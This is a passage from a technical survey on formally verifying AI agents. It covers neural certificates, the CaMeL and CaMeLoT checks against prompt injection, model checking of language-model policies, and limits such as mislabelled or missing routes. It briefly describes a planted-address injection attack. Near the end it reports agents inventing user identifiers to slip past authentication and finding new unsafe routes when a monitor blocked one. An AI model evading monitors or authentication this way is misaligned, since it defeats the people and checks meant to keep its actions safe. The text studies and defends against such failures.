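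Anand and colleagues cover every property that a finite automaton on sequences can check, including GF halt. This class excludes AG EF halt because it is not a condition on single paths.

### Certificates

A certificate leaves the system unchanged and proves something about it. For safety properties, the usual kind is a barrier function. It assigns a number to each state of the system such that

- the number is at most 0 in every starting state;
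- it is above 0 in every bad state;
- no single step leads from a state with a number of at most 0 to one with a number above 0.

For the small recurrent network whose hidden state $z$ starts at 0 and must not exceed 2, $z - 2$ is a barrier function. It starts at −2, never rises, and is above 0 exactly in the bad states, so the system can never reach a bad state. A barrier function expresses an inductive invariant, with the advantage that a program can search for one by adjusting the parameters of a formula or a network.

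For liveness properties, the certificate is a ranking function $V$, whose value cannot fall forever. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) represents $V$ with a neural network. As in ordinary LTL model checking, the method runs the system alongside a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the paths that violate the formula. $V$ must never rise, and it must fall at every step from an accepting state. Since $V$ can therefore fall only finitely many times, no path visits accepting states infinitely often, so no path violates the formula.

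One example is the requirement that the agent eventually halts if the operator sends a stop request at every step. The automaton for violations needs only one state, which is accepting. It follows a path as long as every input is a request and every output is "act". For G, $V$ can be the number of steps to the nearest halt. Each request lowers $V$ until the agent outputs "halt", where the automaton stops. B has no such function, because a request in state l leads back to l.

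The certificate for G proves AG EF halt as well as the LTL formula, because $V$ falls from every state in which G acts, so repeated requests halt G from any state. Once the engineer has fixed what the operator does, a certificate for single paths is enough to prove this branching-time property.

Giacobbe and colleagues find $V$ in two stages:

1. They run the system on random inputs and train the network on the recorded steps. Each step adds to the training error if $V$ rises, or if it fails to fall by a fixed margin where it should.
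2. Once the error is zero, a solver checks both conditions for every possible step. If it finds a step that violates them, training continues with this step included.

The samples affect only how quickly the method finds a certificate. The guarantee comes from the solver, which checks one step at a time, so its work does not grow with the time horizon. The method rounds the network to fixed-precision numbers before the check so that the solver can treat it like the circuit.

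Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 verification problems for hardware designs. For time limits below five hours, it solved on average 34% more problems than nuXmv and 60% more than ABC, both academic tools, and 11% more than the leading commercial model checker. It was at least ten times faster than the academic tools on about a third of the problems. The designs were ordinary digital circuits, so the only neural network was the certificate.

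*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same train-and-check cycle for physical and random systems. There, the cycle can also produce both a controller and a certificate that proves the controller correct.

To certify an existing neural policy, the solver must encode one step of the policy, the environment and the certificate together. This is still far less than the hundreds of steps a bounded check might need. But here too, a harmless policy can fail the check because of a hidden state that no history produces.

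We can conclude little about the policy if the search finds no certificate, because the network that represents $V$ may be too small or training may have got stuck. To show that a recurrent policy violates a liveness property, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden state and can therefore repeat forever. But a policy with real-valued memory can violate the property without ever returning to exactly the same combination, in which case neither a certificate nor a lasso exists.

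## What has been verified in language-model agents

Solvers can analyse one step of a small policy network, but language models are far too large for this. Most researchers who verify language-model agents therefore check something outside the model, such as the plan it has written or the workflow that controls when it runs. A plan of ten tool calls is a small finite-state controller, which a standard model checker can easily check.

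Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such plans. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Nine studies have no single formal basis and rely on methods such as a second language model's judgement or training rewards. Only one of the 38, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model, although language models normally generate text by random sampling. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's behaviour and warns when a violation becomes likely.

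Fifteen of the studies check a plan before the agent acts. These checks can cover the whole plan, but only if it is complete in advance. Eight check actions while the agent runs. This also works for agents that plan as they go, but the guarantees cover only a single action or a short horizon. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas long programming tasks can take hundreds.

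### Checking a plan before it runs

Prompt injection is the planting of malicious instructions in text that an agent may read, such as emails or web pages. CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other reads untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values such as an address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function uses these records to allow or deny the call.

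CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time, and only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their tool works as follows:

1. It parses the program and creates a state for each point in it, with transitions to the possible next steps. It ignores the conditions in the program, so an "if" can go either way and a loop can repeat or end at any time.
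2. It labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and the origin of each argument. Fixed text in the program is the most trusted origin, followed by the user's input, tool outputs and the output of the reading model. A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their origins.
3. It passes this transition system and the relevant policies, written in CTL, to the model checker nuXmv.
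4. If a policy fails, it turns the counterexample into an explanation in plain language and asks the planning model for a corrected plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

One example plan reads the messages in a channel, asks the reading model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The transition system is a line of five states, including a start and an end. The policy $\mathsf{AG}(send \to recipient\_trusted)$ fails at the state where the plan sends the message, because the address came from the reading model. Without this policy, anyone able to post in the channel could plant a false address and receive the message.

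Other policies concern the order of steps. These examples are for an agent that handles security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network:

| Requirement | CTL formula |
|---|---|
| Confirm the affected computer before isolating it | $\mathsf{A}(\neg isolate\;\mathsf{U}\;confirm\_called)$ |
| Request approval before isolating a computer | $\mathsf{AG}(isolate \to approval\_requested)$ |
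| Resolve or escalate every incident ticket | $\mathsf{AG}(open\_ticket \to \mathsf{AF}(resolve \vee escalate))$ |
| Never isolate directly after scanning attachments | $\mathsf{AG}(scan \to \mathsf{AX}\,\neg isolate)$ |

The ticket requirement is a liveness property. CaMeL cannot naturally express it, because no single call violates it.

### How well CaMeLoT worked

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's security policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They could fully express 22 of the 28 policies in CTL. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs.

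They then compared the two systems on 97 tasks, with plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 cases, the plan did not do what the user had asked under either system. Of the other 75 plans, both systems allowed 42 and blocked 17. CaMeLoT allowed nine that CaMeL blocked, and CaMeL allowed seven that CaMeLoT blocked. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to information that only CaMeL had, such as who can read a file.

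This experiment contained no prompt injections, so it measures agreement between the two systems, not protection against attacks. All 24 plans that CaMeLoT blocked therefore came from ordinary requests. Some of these plans may have been risky, but blocking them still leaves the user without a result. The repair loop, which was almost entirely switched off, might have fixed some of them.

For the security-alert agent, the researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each violating a different policy. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen policies that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this result does not measure how often real plans are unsafe. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans from requests designed to produce bad ones, including a request from a user in a hurry who asked the agent to skip the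 approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four plans.

CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. A language model fills in a fixed form, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*", and ordinary code translates the form into CTL. The extracted set of required actions was exactly right for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. In 20 hand-made cases, the extracted formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every incorrect one.

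Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples. This seems right for the policies in the table, but not for all the extracted requirements. One user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything seems suspicious. The extracted formula is

$$\mathsf{AG}(get\_transactions \to \mathsf{EF}\;update\_password),$$

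which resembles AG EF halt and which LTL cannot express either.

With the conditions missing, this formula may be true only because of a path that the real plan cannot take. For example, a plan that changes the password only if a transaction exceeds an impossibly large amount would pass the check. A loop that can repeat forever can instead cause a false alarm, because a requirement that something eventually happens after the loop will fail unless a fairness condition excludes endless repetition.

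### Checking the model's own choices

A language model can be included in the verification if its task is small enough. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the model as a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the action and on chance.

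The program starts in the initial state, describes it in a prompt and extracts an action from the language model's answer. It then does the same for every state that this action could lead to, until it finds no new ones. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result is a finite Markov chain, for which the model checker Storm can calculate the probability of any PCTL property.

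The experiments covered five small open models. In one task, the agent has to cross a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes. Four of the models fell into a hole with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its Markov chain had only four states. Under the grid's rules, an agent can avoid the holes within four states only by staying in the top row and always answering "up". This policy satisfies the safety property, but the agent slides left and right along the edge forever and never reaches the goal.

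Querying the models took most of the computing time. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours on the 17 states of the grid and did not finish a stock-trading task within five hours. Current models are much stronger than the five tested, so the probabilities are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The method would also work for a stronger model, as long as its answers are repeatable and it keeps no memory between steps. The second condition rules out agents with a growing transcript. The guarantee also covers only the tested combination of prompt wording, model and answer parser, so changing any of them would require a new check.

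*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks text generation directly. Each partial text is a state, and its successors add one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ ways to add five tokens, so the method keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It selects them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit, and merges all the others into a single end state.

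In one test, Mistral 7B continued the words "The player won because" by five tokens. Each step kept enough candidate tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15 tokens. This gave about 255,000 states and took 13 hours. The calculated probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 3.65%. Each step can omit a fifth of the probability, or more if the 15-token limit applies first, so five steps can omit $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ or more. The 3.65% is therefore only a lower bound, and a result of zero would not show that such text is impossible.

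Another approach has the language model produce a policy that is easier to check. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, asks a language model to write all the weights of a network with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Storm then checks the network in environments with up to 16,496 states. The network does not change once written, so the result of the check does not depend on the language model's reliability. In the main experiment, the first network in each of 18 runs achieved the highest success probability possible for any policy.

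In a further experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of all states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions, which raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Without the check, a developer comparing the two networks by their share of optimal actions would have chosen the one that always failed. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model restored the probability to 1.

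### What the labels mean

A proof about labels is useful only if the labels mean what the engineer thinks they mean. In CaMeLoT, for example, the label "approval_requested" means that the plan called the approval tool, not that anyone approved. The safe plan for the security-alert agent requests approval and isolates the computer in the next step, regardless of the reply. Unless the approval tool stops the plan after a refusal, the plan satisfies the policy even when it isolates a computer that the team decided not to isolate.

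Labels that record tool calls are easy to verify because the interpreter makes the calls, but labels such as "harmful" or "biased" usually come from a classifier or a scoring function, which can make errors. If a classifier misses some harmful outputs, an agent can produce them even though a model checker has proved that it never produces an output labelled harmful. The label "halt" can also mislead, because a background process that the agent started may continue after the agent has stopped.

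Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 temporal-logic properties for systems in which a host agent divides a request into subtasks and assigns them to other agents and tools. One property requires the host to use an outside agent or tool only after a validation module has approved it. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this module works correctly, so the property guarantees that the host never uses an unapproved tool, but not that the approved tools are safe. The paper does not run a model checker on the properties, and it leaves extracting models from real code to future work.

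Their list also includes a formula that does not match its description. The property is described as always being able to reach a state in which the host replies to the user, but the formula, EF *reply*, only requires a reply to be possible from the start, not from every later point. The example controller B satisfies EF *halt* in the same way, because the operator can halt it if the first input is not a stop request. The formula that matches the description is AG EF *reply*.

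Some of the properties are also stricter in combination than they appear individually:

- Every request eventually gets a reply.
- The host replies only after it has started every subtask.
- It starts a subtask only after all the subtasks on which it depends have succeeded.
- A subtask that ends in a final error stays in that state forever.

If a subtask that others depend on ends in a final error, the host can never start the others, so it can never reply, even to report the error. Any system in which such an error can occur therefore violates the listed properties, unless the host replaces the whole set of subtasks. A satisfiability check could reveal this before anyone builds the system, because adding the requirement that such an error be possible makes the properties unsatisfiable.

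Language models make similar mistakes when they translate requirements into formal languages. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems with valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a syntax check will not find the remaining errors in meaning. CaMeLoT's fixed forms prevent malformed formulas but can still express the wrong requirement. Testing each formula on one plan that should pass and one that should fail, as Nikolaou and colleagues did in their 20 hand-made cases, helps catch these errors.

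### Routes missing from the model

The proof also requires the model of the environment to include everything the agent can do. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked most unsafe actions, but few tasks ended safely and correctly because the model omitted some of the routes the agents could take. The agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication, and when the monitor blocked one unsafe route, they found others.

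A model can also end too early. Gross took six taxi networks that had completed two jobs with probability 1 and tested them on a third. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check could not detect these two failures because its model ended after the second job.

CaMeLoT is less exposed to this problem than a check on an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, because the interpreter runs only the plan that passed. However, it treats every tool as a black box, so a policy for the messaging tool does not cover a command-line tool that could send the same message. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest adding a formal description of what each tool requires and guarantees, but someone would then have to check that the descriptions are correct.

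Extra transitions in the model can cause only false alarms when checking AG $\neg$bad. When checking AG EF halt, however, they can add a way to halt that does not exist in the real system, and a missing transition can hide a state from which the agent can no longer halt. One solution is to record two sets of transitions, those that may be possible and those that certainly are, and to use the first set for the AG part and the second for the EF part. If the network might drop a stop request, for example, the transition to "halt" belongs only in the first set.

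### Whether the checks are worth making

The checks are still useful under these assumptions, because many agent systems have faults that even a simple model reveals. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks the workflow graphs of agents built with four common frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy that requires human approval. Checking a graph with up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second, so a team can run the check after every change.

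Enforcing a temporal property doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Agent-C, another tool in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one while the language model is still writing it. With GPT-5, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agents in the study with the invented identifiers did much worse, perhaps because their monitor only blocked actions, without offering an alternative.

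The evidence for all these methods is still limited. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. A repeated search found ten relevant earlier studies that their review had missed. They found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning of the requirements and keeping the agent useful. Most deployed agents also decide what to do as they go, so there is no finished plan to check.

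For now, a failed check is more informative than a passed one. An engineer can follow nuXmv's counterexample through the plan to see whether a reported violation is real, but after a pass the engineer still has to check that the labels are accurate and no routes are missing. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's own checks on while an approved plan runs.
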